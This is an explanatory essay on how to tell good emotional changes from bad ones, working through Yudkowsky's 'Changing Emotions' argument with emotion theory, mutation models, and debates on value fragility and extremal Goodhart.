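# Telling Good Emotional Change from Bad, and Why Random Replacement of Human Emotions Would Do Harm

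## What it means to change an emotion, and the question this raises

Emotional change is any lasting alteration in what a person feels, in what triggers the feeling, or in what the feeling moves the person to do. Most of it is unplanned. Children grow into adults who fall in love, grief fades, and people stop liking things they once adored. Some of it is deliberate, as when therapy helps someone terrified of flying to board a plane. Writers on the far future have asked about a much stronger power, the ability to edit emotions directly by rebuilding the brain. Some of those edits look like improvements and others like disasters, and it isn't obvious what separates the two.

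Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, raised the problem in *Changing Emotions* (2009), one of a series of blog essays on what would make life in a distant future worth living. He is not against the idea. The essay opens with a passage from Greg Bear's science fiction novel *Eon*, in which a character with a redesigned mind describes emotions that no human has ever had, and Yudkowsky writes that he is basically on board with this as "a fine and desirable future". What bothers him is how casually people talk about getting there. He spends most of the essay on what it would take to give a man a woman's brain, and then, in the last few lines, he offers a short argument. Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

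1. Human emotions cannot stay exactly as they are forever.
2. Some changes to them would be desirable.
3. Replacing them at random would probably be undesirable on average.
4. So there must be criteria that distinguish good emotional changes from bad ones.

The essay's last words are "What are they?", and Yudkowsky does not answer.

Step 1 gets the least support. Yudkowsky asks whether anyone still wants to be eating chocolate-chip cookies when the last sun grows cold and assumes that nobody does, but somebody might. A reader who replied under the heading *My $0.02 (or 1 utilon, if you prefer)* gave a better reason for changing our emotions. The reader argued that emotions are one part of a larger system, so if people make themselves more intelligent and remake their surroundings, the system changes even if their emotions don't. A craving for sugar that served people well when sugar was scarce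 has a very different effect in a supermarket. This shows only that keeping the old emotions is risky, which is less than step 1 claims. But the conclusion doesn't depend on step 1, because steps 2 and 3 are enough to establish it. Step 1 adds urgency, because people who could safely refuse every change wouldn't need criteria for judging changes.

Anyone who thinks a phobia is worth curing will find step 2 hard to deny. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which the next four sections test. They cover why random replacement should do harm, whether losing one value is enough to ruin the rest, how far changing one emotion disturbs the whole mind, and whether anyone can call a new set of values worse without simply assuming the old set.

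Step 4 follows from the earlier steps if "criteria" means whatever makes the good changes good and the bad ones bad, but not if it means a rule that a person could state and apply before making a change. For example, some sentences are funny and random strings of words almost never are, so something must make the difference, but nobody has a rule that sorts them. The same could be true of emotions. Four later sections cover candidates for such a rule: approval by the person's old values, approval by the new ones, the match between an emotion and its object, and the way the change comes about.

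People who have no rule for judging changes can still take precautions. Three weeks after the essay, Yudkowsky summarized his advice in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), which recommends asking what changing the environment could achieve before altering minds, and then preferring small changes to big ones. The reader who replied to him suggested temporary changes. A person would live with an altered mind for an hour or a century, switch back automatically with memories as intact as possible, and then decide whether to return for good. Both proposals limit the damage from a mistake, but neither defines what a mistake would be. The reader admitted having no good answer on criteria and allowed that a person might, after such a trial, choose a state that he or she considers wrong.

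### The parts of an emotion

In *The Motivational Theory of Emotions*, Scarantino writes that having an emotion usually involves appraising something in a particular way, feeling a particular way, and being motivated to act in a particular way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman called Alea who opens her fridge and finds spoiled food.

The trigger is that Alea sees the food and takes it to be foul. Whether an emotion occurs depends on how the person sees the thing in front of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* also makes this point. For example, someone revolted by blue mould on a forgotten stew may happily eat it in Roquefort. Alea then feels nauseous, and her heart slows. Philosophers and psychologists call this felt side of an emotion affect, which includes how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is. Finally, the disgust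 makes her wrinkle her nose and think about getting rid of the food, and gives her a strong urge not to touch or eat it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) divides emotion more finely, into six components, and lists bodily changes, facial expression and the focusing of attention separately. It also sorts theories of emotion into three traditions according to the part they treat as essential. William James, the nineteenth-century psychologist, held that an emotion is the feeling of one's own bodily changes. Other theorists identify it with an evaluation, so that fear is a way of taking something to be dangerous. Still others identify it with a motivational state, such as a readiness to flee.

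This dispute affects how we describe a change. Suppose a drug took away only Alea's nausea, so that she still saw the food as foul and still threw it away. James would have to say that her disgust had gone. Someone who identifies disgust with the urge to reject could reply that she still has it, without the unpleasantness. We can ask whether the drug did her any good without settling this dispute. A lasting change in any of the three parts is an emotional change.

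The proviso is there because the word "emotion" covers both passing episodes and standing dispositions. If Alea fears dogs, she is disposed to feel afraid when a dog is near, even if she feels no fear the rest of the day. A sedative taken before a flight suppresses an episode of fear but doesn't change the disposition to fear flying. Successful therapy does change the disposition, which is the kind of change Yudkowsky's question is about.

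Dispositions can also be hard to change. People go on fearing things that they sincerely judge to be harmless, and philosophers call such emotions recalcitrant. Changing an emotion therefore differs from changing someone's mind about the facts, because the fear can remain after the person stops believing there is a danger.

### Kinds of emotional change

Changes to a disposition come in at least five kinds.

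- Adding an emotion. Growing up does this, since a small child doesn't feel romantic love and can hardly imagine it. Bear's novel has more exotic cases, among them a true reverse of pain, which works as a "warning" of healing and growth.
- Removing one. Someone stops feeling envy altogether, whoever gets the promotion.
- Attaching an emotion to different objects. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, imagines a man called Rafael who thinks that sports fans are generally wasting their time, until he lives in Munich during the European football championship of 2008. Soon he is frustrated when Spain scores and disappointed when Germany loses. He presumably knew frustration and disappointment already. He had just never felt them about football.
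- Making an emotion stronger or weaker. Therapy might bring a fear of flying down from terror to mere nerves.
- Replacing the whole set. This one is imaginary. A person goes to sleep with ordinary human emotions and wakes up thrilled by staircases, ashamed of rain and indifferent to their own children.

None of these kinds of change is good or bad in itself. Removing a fear of spiders is probably an improvement, and removing a parent's love for a child is probably a catastrophe, though both are removals. Size isn't a reliable guide either, since a small change in what a person loves could matter more than a large one in what makes them laugh.

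Random replacement means exchanging a person's emotions or values for others picked without regard to their worth. Nobody is proposing it. Yudkowsky's critic pointed out that deliberate changes needn't be random, since one could spend centuries trying changes recommended by some of the billions of other people in the world. That's true, but it doesn't weaken the argument, which uses the random case as a comparison. If emotions picked at random turned out as well as emotions chosen with care, there would be no reason to recommend one change over another.

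### Emotions and values

What a person feels is closely tied to what they want. A terminal value is something wanted for its own sake, while an instrumental value is wanted for what it brings. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) illustrates the difference with someone whose sister has pneumonia. This person wants to give her penicillin and wants her to live, and English uses the same word "want" for both. But they want to give her the drug only because it would help her live, and they would fight to keep it away from her if it were going to kill her.

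A person can value something for its own sake and still give it up for something more important. Yudkowsky says that if saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would cry for a while and withhold the penicillin, though he would still value her life for itself. He uses a simple model of decision-making to distinguish terminal values from instrumental ones. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the decider wants it, and a separate set of probabilities records how likely each outcome is, given each action. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given that action. The decider picks the action with the highest expected utility. Terminal values are in the utility function, while instrumental values depend on the probabilities, which represent beliefs about what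 leads to what.

In his example the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't, so giving it scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3. The first row below shows this case. The second row changes only the belief, and the third changes only the value.

| Wants the sister to | Chance she lives with penicillin | Chance she lives without it | Score for giving it | Score for withholding it |
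|---|---|---|---|---|
| live | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| live | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| die | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The people in the second and third rows both keep the penicillin in the cupboard. A doctor with good evidence can persuade the one who is mistaken about the drug, because that person's instrumental values will change as soon as the belief does. The one who wants the sister dead already has the medical facts right, so the doctor has nothing to correct.

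Real people are messier than the model. Yudkowsky notes that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" don't feel like different sorts of conviction, although the first is probably a means to something else. Even "reducing crime" is mostly a means to protecting human lives and happiness. Working out which of one's values are terminal takes effort, and people often get it wrong. So someone who sets out to change an emotion may not know which sort of value the emotion involves.

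Emotions and values are linked, then, but how tightly? Ordinary vocabulary suggests a close connection. Tappolet and Rossi (2015), in *What is value?*, observe that "admirable" and "shameful" plainly have something to do with admiration and shame. Kubala's paper contains a more exact proposal, which comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. On Scheffler's account, to value opera for its own sake a person has to meet four conditions:

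1. They believe that opera is good, valuable or worthy.
2. They are prone to various emotions about it, such as ecstasy at the finale of *Götterdämmerung* or disappointment when bad weather cancels a performance.
3. They experience those emotions as appropriate.
4. They treat considerations to do with opera as reasons for acting.

Proneness to emotion is only one item on that list, and a person can meet some of the conditions without the others. Someone can judge the Icelandic sagas to be valuable and feel nothing much about them. Kubala argues that people can also value something without judging it valuable, and that Scheffler's first condition should therefore be dropped. Rafael, for example, feels the highs and lows of football, finds those feelings fitting and arranges his evenings around matches, but denies that following the sport is a worthy pursuit. Kubala thinks he values it regardless,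 and that the same goes for someone devoted to a trashy television show. Kubala points out that if such a viewer valued the show only as a way to relax, they would give it up without any sense of loss once an equally good way to relax came along, and plenty of viewers wouldn't.

An emotion can also change while a person's values stay the same. A medical student who used to feel faint at the sight of blood gets over it and still wants patients to live. This is one of the easiest kinds of emotional change to approve of, because it helps the student get what they already wanted.

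Other changes also alter what a person values. Scheffler and Kubala disagree about the role of belief, but both hold that valuing something for its own sake requires being prone to emotions about it. An opera lover who lost all emotion about opera would no longer value it in this way, even if she still dutifully believed in the greatness of Wagner. Replacing all of someone's emotions at random would therefore replace much of what that person values for its own sake. This is presumably why Yudkowsky moves so quickly from random emotions to people who want "what is prime, instead of what's right", where prime numbers stand for any arbitrary goal. It also helps to explain his warning about meddling with emotions: "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." For example, someone who has come to want the sister dead will not look for a way to undo the change.

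## Why random replacement is expected to do harm

Yudkowsky's argument relies on the claim that random replacement would make things worse on average. In *Changing Emotions* he imagines rolling dice for our emotions, but he doesn't say what the dice would select from, and the outcome depends heavily on that. Selecting from every goal a mind could possibly have would almost certainly be a catastrophe, while selecting from the emotions of people now alive might leave some of us better off.

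The widest range to draw a random replacement from is all possible motivational systems, meaning any set of goals and feelings that could drive a mind's behaviour. Few of them have anything to do with people. They include wanting prime numbers and wanting there to be an even number of sheep in Wales. Someone given the goal about sheep would keep eating only because starving would stop them from counting sheep, and would keep up with friends only if the friends helped with the counting.

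The list of possible goals is infinite, so a random draw cannot give every goal the same chance. It has to favour some, for example by giving simpler goals better odds. A weighting that favoured human-like goals would produce a much better result, but somebody would have to choose that weighting for its results, so the draw would no longer be independent of the goals' worth.

### Reshuffling human emotions

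A less drastic draw keeps the human emotions and the human triggers and scrambles only the pairing. Suppose a person has ten emotional responses, one for each of ten triggers, and a machine deals the responses out again at random, using each of them once. It might come out like this:

| Trigger | Response before | Response after |
|---|---|---|
| A snarling dog | fear | tenderness |
| Rotten food | disgust | fear |
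| A friend's death | grief | amusement |
| An insult | anger | gratitude |
| A good joke | amusement | shame |
| Their own child | tenderness | disgust |
| An unsolved puzzle | curiosity | curiosity |
| Having been cruel | shame | pride |
| A stranger's kindness | gratitude | anger |
| Finishing a hard job | pride | grief |

Only puzzles kept their old response, which was curiosity. Each of the ten triggers has a one in ten chance of getting its old response back, so on average one of them will. The chance that none will is about 37% (1,334,961 of the 3,628,800 possible deals), and the chance that at least half will is about 0.4%. With a hundred triggers, the average is still one, so the share that keep their old response falls from 10% to 1%.

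Some mismatches do no harm. The person in the table fears rotten food instead of finding it disgusting, and still won't eat it. A reshuffle can also break up a bad pairing, such as terror at harmless spiders. If one of the ten original pairings was bad, the machine has a 90% chance of removing it, but on average it also breaks 8.1 of the nine that were fine. So the expected harm depends on most of the original pairings being tolerably good. Someone whose responses were nearly all wrong would have little to lose, but also little to gain, because a random reshuffle puts any given response in its proper place only one time in ten.

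### Taking on a stranger's emotions

The case for harm is much weaker when the replacement emotions are drawn from living people. Suppose a lottery gave everyone alive somebody else's emotional profile. The world would contain the same profiles as before, so whatever scale we used to rate them, the average would stay the same and the gains and losses would cancel out. Someone with severe depression would very likely be better off.

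Yudkowsky calls a change of sex close to a best case in one respect, because the resulting kind of mind is already "extensively tested as a coherent mind" and society has a place for it. The stranger's emotional profile has also been tested as part of a coherent mind.

The trouble comes from attaching the profile to a different life. Suppose the stranger is a devoted father in Lisbon. If the recipient gets his general disposition to love one's own children, they will still love their own children, perhaps more than before. If they get his love for his two children in particular, they will miss people they have never met and feel nothing for their own children. The same applies to friends, work and home. Random replacement of this kind would therefore probably still do harm on average, but somebody miserable enough could reasonably take the gamble.

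### Small random changes

The mildest random replacement changes a person's emotions slightly, in a random direction. The person might become a little more easily frightened and a little less amused by puns. The best tool for thinking about such a change is a geometric model from evolutionary biology, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher used in 1930 to work out how likely a random mutation is to help an organism. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016) sets out the model in full.

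The model treats an organism with n traits as a point in a space with one dimension per trait. The best combination of traits is also a point in this space, at distance d from the organism. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and helps if it brings the organism closer to the best point. To apply the model to emotions, we can treat each trait as the strength of one response to one trigger.

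Let θ be the angle between the step and the straight line to the best point. After the step, the squared distance to the best point is d² + r² − 2dr cos θ, which is smaller than d² only if cos θ is greater than r/2d. When there are many traits, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the line, and cos θ roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The chance that the step helps is therefore about

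1 − Φ(r√n/2d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d set to 1, the formula gives these chances of improvement:

| Size of step (r) | 25 traits | 100 traits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.6% | under 0.0001% |

A tiny random step helps slightly less than half the time, while a short enough step uphill always helps, so direction matters a great deal for short steps. Larger steps do badly because they overshoot. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) includes the extreme case, in which even a step aimed straight at the best point makes things worse if it is longer than 2d, twice the distance to that point.

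If the worth of a set of emotions falls with its squared distance from the best set, random change does harm on average, even when it is a nudge with a 40% chance of improvement. Averaged over all directions, the term with cos θ cancels out, and the squared distance grows by r². A nudge of 0.1 raises it only from 1 to 1.01, while a step of 1 doubles it. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* gives the same result on another scale, where a step of length m changes performance by −m²/2 on average. Full replacement is a very long step for anyone whose emotions are in reasonable order, because it moves nearly every trait a long way at once.

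### What happens with real mutations

Biologists can check how random changes affect a living thing's success in leaving descendants. According to a review by Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, most single mutations have no effect or do slight harm, and only a small fraction help.

Some of the best measurements come from the bacterium *E. coli*. Couce, Limdi and colleagues inserted stretches of DNA throughout its genome, usually knocking out a gene each time, and measured how well the altered bacteria competed (*Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, 2024). Most insertions changed fitness by no more than 2–3%. Beyond that range, harmful effects far outnumbered helpful ones. About 0.9% of insertions clearly helped the ancestral bacteria, and only 0.5% helped bacteria that had spent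 50,000 generations adapting to the same laboratory conditions.

The share of mutations that do serious harm varies widely. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* (Lin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 species and subspecies. It estimates that 22–47% of mutations that alter a protein cut fitness by 1% or more in mammals, against 0–5.4% in insects and birds. That fits Fisher's model if mammals count as more complex, since in that model a mutation is more likely to do harm when an organism has more traits. However, the paper's main estimates assume that no mutation helps, so they can't show how rare helpful mutations are. For the virus that causes COVID-19, *Near Neutral Selectionist Theories (NNST) for SARS-CoV-2* puts the strongly harmful share at 84–92% and the helpful share at roughly 1%.

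The exact share of mutations that are helpful is unsettled, and some recent work has found more than biologists used to expect. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution*, estimated that around 1% of protein-altering mutations are helpful, which is high by earlier standards but still a tiny minority. Zhang, a co-author, cautioned in SciTechDaily's report that the data came from yeast and *E. coli*, which are both single-celled. *Scaling the fitness effects of mutations* also reports that helpful mutations are much more common in the small plant *Arabidopsis* than the older literature predicted.

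These studies are evidence about small changes, since a mutation typically alters one gene out of thousands and leaves the rest of a working organism in place. Replacing a whole set of emotions at random is more like writing a genome in random letters, which wouldn't produce an organism.

### Where the comparison with mutation is weak

Biologists have a measure of success, but nobody has a comparable one for values. According to *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, Fisher's model assumes a single best combination of traits. If no set of emotions is best, d is undefined and the formula can't be used.

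The argument would be weakened less if there were several best sets of emotions, though a long jump away from one might happen to land on another. Biologists often find several peaks. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) describes 15 measurements of how combinations of mutations in one gene affect bacteria under different drugs, and 14 of them had more than one local peak.

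With many traits, though, the jump is still very unlikely to succeed. Suppose a set of emotions is acceptable only if each of 25 traits falls in the right half of its range. A blind draw gets all 25 right about once in 34 million tries. If a thousand quite different combinations were acceptable, it would succeed about once in 34,000. Tolerance for error helps much more. If getting any 20 of the 25 right were enough, a blind draw would succeed about once in 490 tries, even with a single acceptable combination. The odds therefore depend heavily on whether one bad trait can spoil the rest, which is the claim of value fragility.

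The harm also depends on the shape of the peak. *Fisher's Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation* describes one version of the model in which the top is a flat plateau with steep edges. Most small changes on the plateau make no difference, and the harm comes suddenly at the edge. This version may be closer to the truth about emotions, since people with very different temperaments live well.

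The risk also depends on how good human emotions are now, so a pessimist about human nature should worry less about random change. If people were ten times further from the best state, so that d was 10, the chance of improvement from a step of size 1 with 25 traits would rise from 0.6% to 40%. An experiment with viruses shows the same pattern. *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations* (Silander, Tenaillon and Chao, 2007) estimated that 16% of mutations helped in populations with low fitness and none did in populations with high fitness. But in Fisher's model, a random change never has more than a 50% chance of helping, however bad the starting point.

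### The objection from evolution

Eyes, wings and human beings evolved through random mutation. If random changes usually do harm, how did they lead to anything good?

Mutation only supplies variants. Organisms with harmful mutations tend to leave fewer descendants, so helpful mutations accumulate. The bacteria Couce and colleagues studied had gained more than 70% in fitness over the generations, even though helpful mutations were rare.

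The experiment by Silander and colleagues also shows what happens when selection is weak. They exposed all their virus populations to a chemical that causes random mutations, and 90 times they let only a limited number of viruses found the next round. When only three or ten viruses did so, luck largely decided which ones, and all six populations that started out fit declined. When 30 or 100 did, fitter viruses were more reliably among them, and five of the six populations ended up fitter than their ancestor.

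The small populations eventually stopped declining because helpful mutations became more common as fitness fell. Selection can also fail when there are too many mutations. *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* reports that *E. coli* adapts less well when its mutation rate is very high.

When a person's emotions change, they decide which changes to keep mostly by their other values. Someone whose new medication makes them indifferent to music may go back to the doctor because they still want to be a person who enjoys it. If a random draw replaces all their values, they lose that reason to go back, and they can judge the result only by values that came from the same draw. This problem doesn't arise in evolution, because no mutation can change the fact that organisms which starve leave no descendants.

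This reply has two limits. First, it doesn't apply when a change affects only one emotion, because people can still use their remaining values to notice a mistake. Second, natural selection would continue regardless of what people want. Those who drew indifference to food would die, and those who drew a strong wish to survive and have children would multiply. But this process selects for survival and reproduction, and values that serve both very well can still be horrible.

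Suppose a friend or a hospital keeps a record of what the person used to care about, judges each result by it, and restores the person whenever the result is worse. This brings selection back, and the objection regains much of its force, because random draws plus a competent judge can find improvements. How long that takes depends on the kind of draw. With 25 traits and d at 1, steps of size 0.1 would need two or three tries on average to produce an improvement, and steps of size 1 would need about 160. If only one arrangement of the ten reshuffled responses were right, finding it would take an average of 3.6 million tries. A sensible judge would therefore stick to small changes, which would no longer be random replacement. Each draw is still expected to do harm by itself, and the procedure is worth trying only because the judge can reject the result.

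Rejecting bad changes doesn't prevent all the harm, either. Evolution's failures die, but here a person has to live through each failure, possibly as a parent who can't stand their own child. The altered person may not want to go back, so the friend has to be willing to overrule them, a problem that any reversible trial would share. The friend can also recognise a change as an improvement only if it is one by the old values. If the person used to be indifferent to cruelty to animals and a random change made them care about it, the friend would see a defect and change them back.

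## Whether losing one value ruins the rest

A blind draw of 25 traits almost never succeeds if all 25 have to be right, but it succeeds far more often if 20 are enough. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that human values are closer to the first case. "A single blow and all value shatters," he writes, although he adds that only some blows would do this.

The essay is about the far future. Yudkowsky imagines minds powerful enough to decide what becomes of the galaxies, gives them nearly all human values, and asks what they would do. He concludes that unless whatever shapes the future inherits our morals in detail, along with our standards for revising them, the future will contain "almost nothing of worth". He would welcome a civilization so strange that he couldn't begin to understand its pleasures, but he thinks minds without our values would mostly make something dull, such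 as a universe full of paperclips.

### Three minds with one value missing

Suppose a mind has every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It still loves beauty, friendship and discovery, so it looks for the experience that combines them best and then replays it forever, giving up everything else it could have done.

The remaining values can't make up for the loss of boredom, because none of them counts repetition as a drawback. Say the best experience is worth 10 the first time and the second best 9. A mind without boredom scores ten days of the best experience at 100, and ten days of alternating between the two at 95. Someone who values each repeat of an experience half as much as the time before scores them at about 20 and 37. Making the mind care more about beauty wouldn't help, since beauty is part of why it chose that experience.

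Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) argues that an intelligent mind could do without boredom. A mind that never tries anything new will miss better options, but boredom is only one way of exploring. An efficient agent could explore for as long as the search was likely to be worthwhile, then spend nearly all its time on the best thing it had found. Humans want regular novelty for its own sake, even if evolution first gave us that desire as a means of exploring.

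Human boredom is also oddly specific. MinibearRex's 2013 summary of the essay points out that we want to get bored with playing one level of a video game but not with breathing, and that changing the shade of the pixels doesn't make it a new level. A mind with a slightly different kind of boredom might be content with new shades forever. Yudkowsky's answer works best for a mind that has run out of things worth finding. If there were always better experiences to find, even a mind without boredom would keep looking, and its future would be less monotonous than he suggests.

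Yudkowsky's next example is a mind that wants the feelings humans most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, though it has done none of these things. Its curiosity, love and kindness don't prevent this, because fake experiences satisfy all three. Yudkowsky compares the mind to an experience machine, an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In 1974, Nozick asked whether people would plug into a device that offered only pleasant simulated experiences.

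Most people say they would not plug into the experience machine, and Nozick took this as evidence that they value reality itself. Some philosophers now doubt that inference. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that the best explanation for the refusal is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, tells people that their present life is a simulation and offers to unplug them, and argues that responses to this version also point to bias. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* lists other possible distortions, including doubts about whether the machine would work and reluctance to give up responsibility for loved ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes this revisionist trend and objections to it.

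The revisionists have weakened the argument from people's refusals, but a biased reason for refusing doesn't show that reality is worthless. They do show that Yudkowsky's example relies on the reader caring about reality, so anyone who cares only about how a life feels should say that this mind has lost nothing.

The last mind has every human value except the value we place on experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him. But he thinks a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist. In his view, the other values can't make up for this, because a discovery or a work of art is worth something only if somebody experiences it. Someone who thinks knowledge is good in itself would see this future as badly damaged but still worth something.

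### Adding and multiplying

In all three examples, the values combine as if multiplied, so if one is zero, the result is zero. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill develop this idea in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future. The table compares adding with multiplying for five values, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Scores of the five values | Average | Product |
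|---|---|---|
| All at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four at 1, one at 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| All at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Four at 1, one at 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill also draw each of the five scores at random between 0 and 1. The average score is then 0.5, but the expected product is only about 0.03. Even a future better than three quarters of the others has a product of 0.034.

They give the example of someone with good friends, money and physical health but severe depression, whose life may be closer in quality to the typical life than to the best ones. That seems right, but it supports a milder claim than Yudkowsky's, since the person has lost a great deal but their friendships are still worth something. Multiplying the scores for different values gives total ruin only when one score falls to zero or very near it, and it is an assumption of the model that our values multiply at all.

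### What counts as a small error

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, doubts that value is so fragile. The usual examples leave out a value entirely, which she compares to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A machine that learns what faces look like from many examples instead produces faces that are slightly off but still very much like faces. Grace suspects that values learned in this way would also be close enough to bring about a future we'd recognize as wonderful, though not the very best one. Emotions can also change slightly without being lost, as when a person's sense of humour becomes a little drier.

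The alignment researcher Alex Turner replied that the two sides were arguing about an incomplete question. On his account, fragility is how much worse the outcome gets when something disturbs the motives of whoever is shaping it. That depends on both the disturbance and what happens next, so the question has to specify both. The same flaw could be harmless in a mind with little power and disastrous in one that pursues its goals without limit.

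Turner also mentions a mathematical limit on the damage. Suppose every outcome's score under the new values is within ε of its score under the old ones. A mind that picks the outcome with the highest new score will then lose at most 2ε by the old scores, because it can overrate the outcome it picks by at most ε and underrate the one it should have picked by at most ε. Total ruin therefore requires a large difference between the old and new scores for at least one outcome.

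Deleting boredom hardly changes how a mind rates an ordinary day, but it moves an eternity of replaying the same experience from near the bottom of the mind's ranking to the top. So Grace and Yudkowsky can both be right. Most slight errors may be harmless, but an error that looks slight on a list of values can greatly change how a mind ranks extreme outcomes.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made a related point about the word "slight". Nobody has defined the distance between two sets of values. Two sets that a human considers close may be far apart in a machine's representation, and vice versa. He therefore thinks we should ask under which measures of distance value is fragile.

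In a discussion with Turner he sketched a toy model. Near the best possible state of the world, any smooth measure of value looks like the top of a hill, which can be steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Mathematicians describe the steepness with a grid of numbers called the Hessian, whose eigenvalues give the curvature along the hill's main directions. To see how this works in two dimensions, let x be how far the colour of people's houses is from ideal and y how far the amount of repetition in their lives is from ideal. Suppose the value of the world is

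100 − ½(0.02x² + 20y²).

The eigenvalues are 0.02 and 20, so people barely register colour and care a lot about repetition. Here is the cost of an error of length 2 in various directions:

| Direction of the error | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.04 |
| 5 degrees away from colour only | 0.34 |
| Half way between colour and repetition | 20.02 |
| Repetition only | 40 |

All four errors are the same size, but the worst does a thousand times as much harm as the mildest. In Fisher's model of mutation, by contrast, all errors at the same distance from the best point do equal harm, whatever their direction. A random error in Wentworth's model is likely to do a lot of harm, since it would have to point almost exactly along the flat direction to do little. But if circumstances keep repetition where it should be, even a mind with mistaken values can do little harm, because it can only change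 the colour of the houses.

Wentworth warned that his sketch has many problems. One is that the hill shape is reliable only near the best state, and endless replay is nowhere near it.

### Values under extreme optimization

To optimize is to search for whatever scores highest and bring it about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what happens when a mind does this with enormous power in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He thinks many readers of Yudkowsky come away believing that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values leads somewhere worthless, and he sets out the best argument he has seen for it:

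1. Two slightly different sets of values agree fairly well about familiar situations.
2. A mind that optimizes extremely hard searches a far larger range of possibilities, and there the agreement breaks down.
3. The possibility that scores highest by the wrong values is then no better, by the right ones, than one picked at random.
4. Almost any random arrangement of matter is worthless.

This is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, you can take any line because they all follow the same route. Further out, one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers likewise agree that giving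 to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, but if they took their principles to extremes, they would want completely different universes.

Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, because someone would need to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. Step 3 looks like the weak point, since two things that agree can diverge without either ending up somewhere random.

Nothing in the argument limits how small the difference between the two sets of values can be, so, as Carlsmith points out, it should also apply between two humans. Some of his friends think it would be fine to repeat the best experience forever, or to live in experience machines. If they would still think so after careful reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard they would ruin the future as surely as a machine that wants paperclips. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and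 negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, often think alike and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

Carlsmith applies the reasoning to a single person. People change slightly when they read a book or fall in love, so a strict believer in fragility would have to distrust their own later self. He rejects this conclusion and thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips. One way to avoid the conclusion is to suppose that people would agree after enough reflection, but he notes that nobody has yet defended this. Another is to deny that small differences in values always have such large effects. Anyone who expects a good friend's ideal future to be pretty good has already denied this, and so has less reason to think that every slight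 change in their own emotions would be a disaster.

### People who don't optimize hard

An ordinary person who lost one value would have far less power to act on the change than an agent that controlled a galaxy. Suppose a woman loses her capacity for boredom. She might eat the same breakfast every day and reread the same novel, but she would still get tired and hungry, her employer would still give her new tasks, and her friends would still want to watch different films. She also wouldn't calculate which experience was best and arrange to have nothing else for the rest of her life. Her life would probably become narrower, but much of what was good in it would survive.

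Grace similarly observes that society is already full of people, companies and political processes whose aims don't quite match what is good for everyone, and that laws and social pressure restrain them. She thinks the outcome depends on whether these restraints correct misguided aims faster than those aims gain influence.

These restraints can fail. Severe addiction is closer to hard optimization because one desire overrides most of the others, and it can wreck a life. Great wealth or power removes many of the limits that other people impose. If everybody lost boredom at once, the woman's friends would be happy to watch the film again. But for one ordinary person among unchanged neighbours, getting 20 of 25 traits right is probably a better model than needing all 25. Patients who have lost a single emotion, discussed in the next section, provide a more direct test.

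### Whether futures are either very good or nearly worthless

If value were as fragile as Yudkowsky believes, we might expect possible futures to fall into two groups, with hardly anything in between. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject this view, which they call Dichotomy. They also define it as including the claim that nothing we do can move the future into the gap.

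The answer affects practical decisions. In one example, a strong world government would cut the risk of human extinction from 1% to nothing but make all later civilization 5% less valuable. If a surviving future without that government is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95. Someone who assumed that all surviving futures were about equally good would accept it and so choose the worse option.

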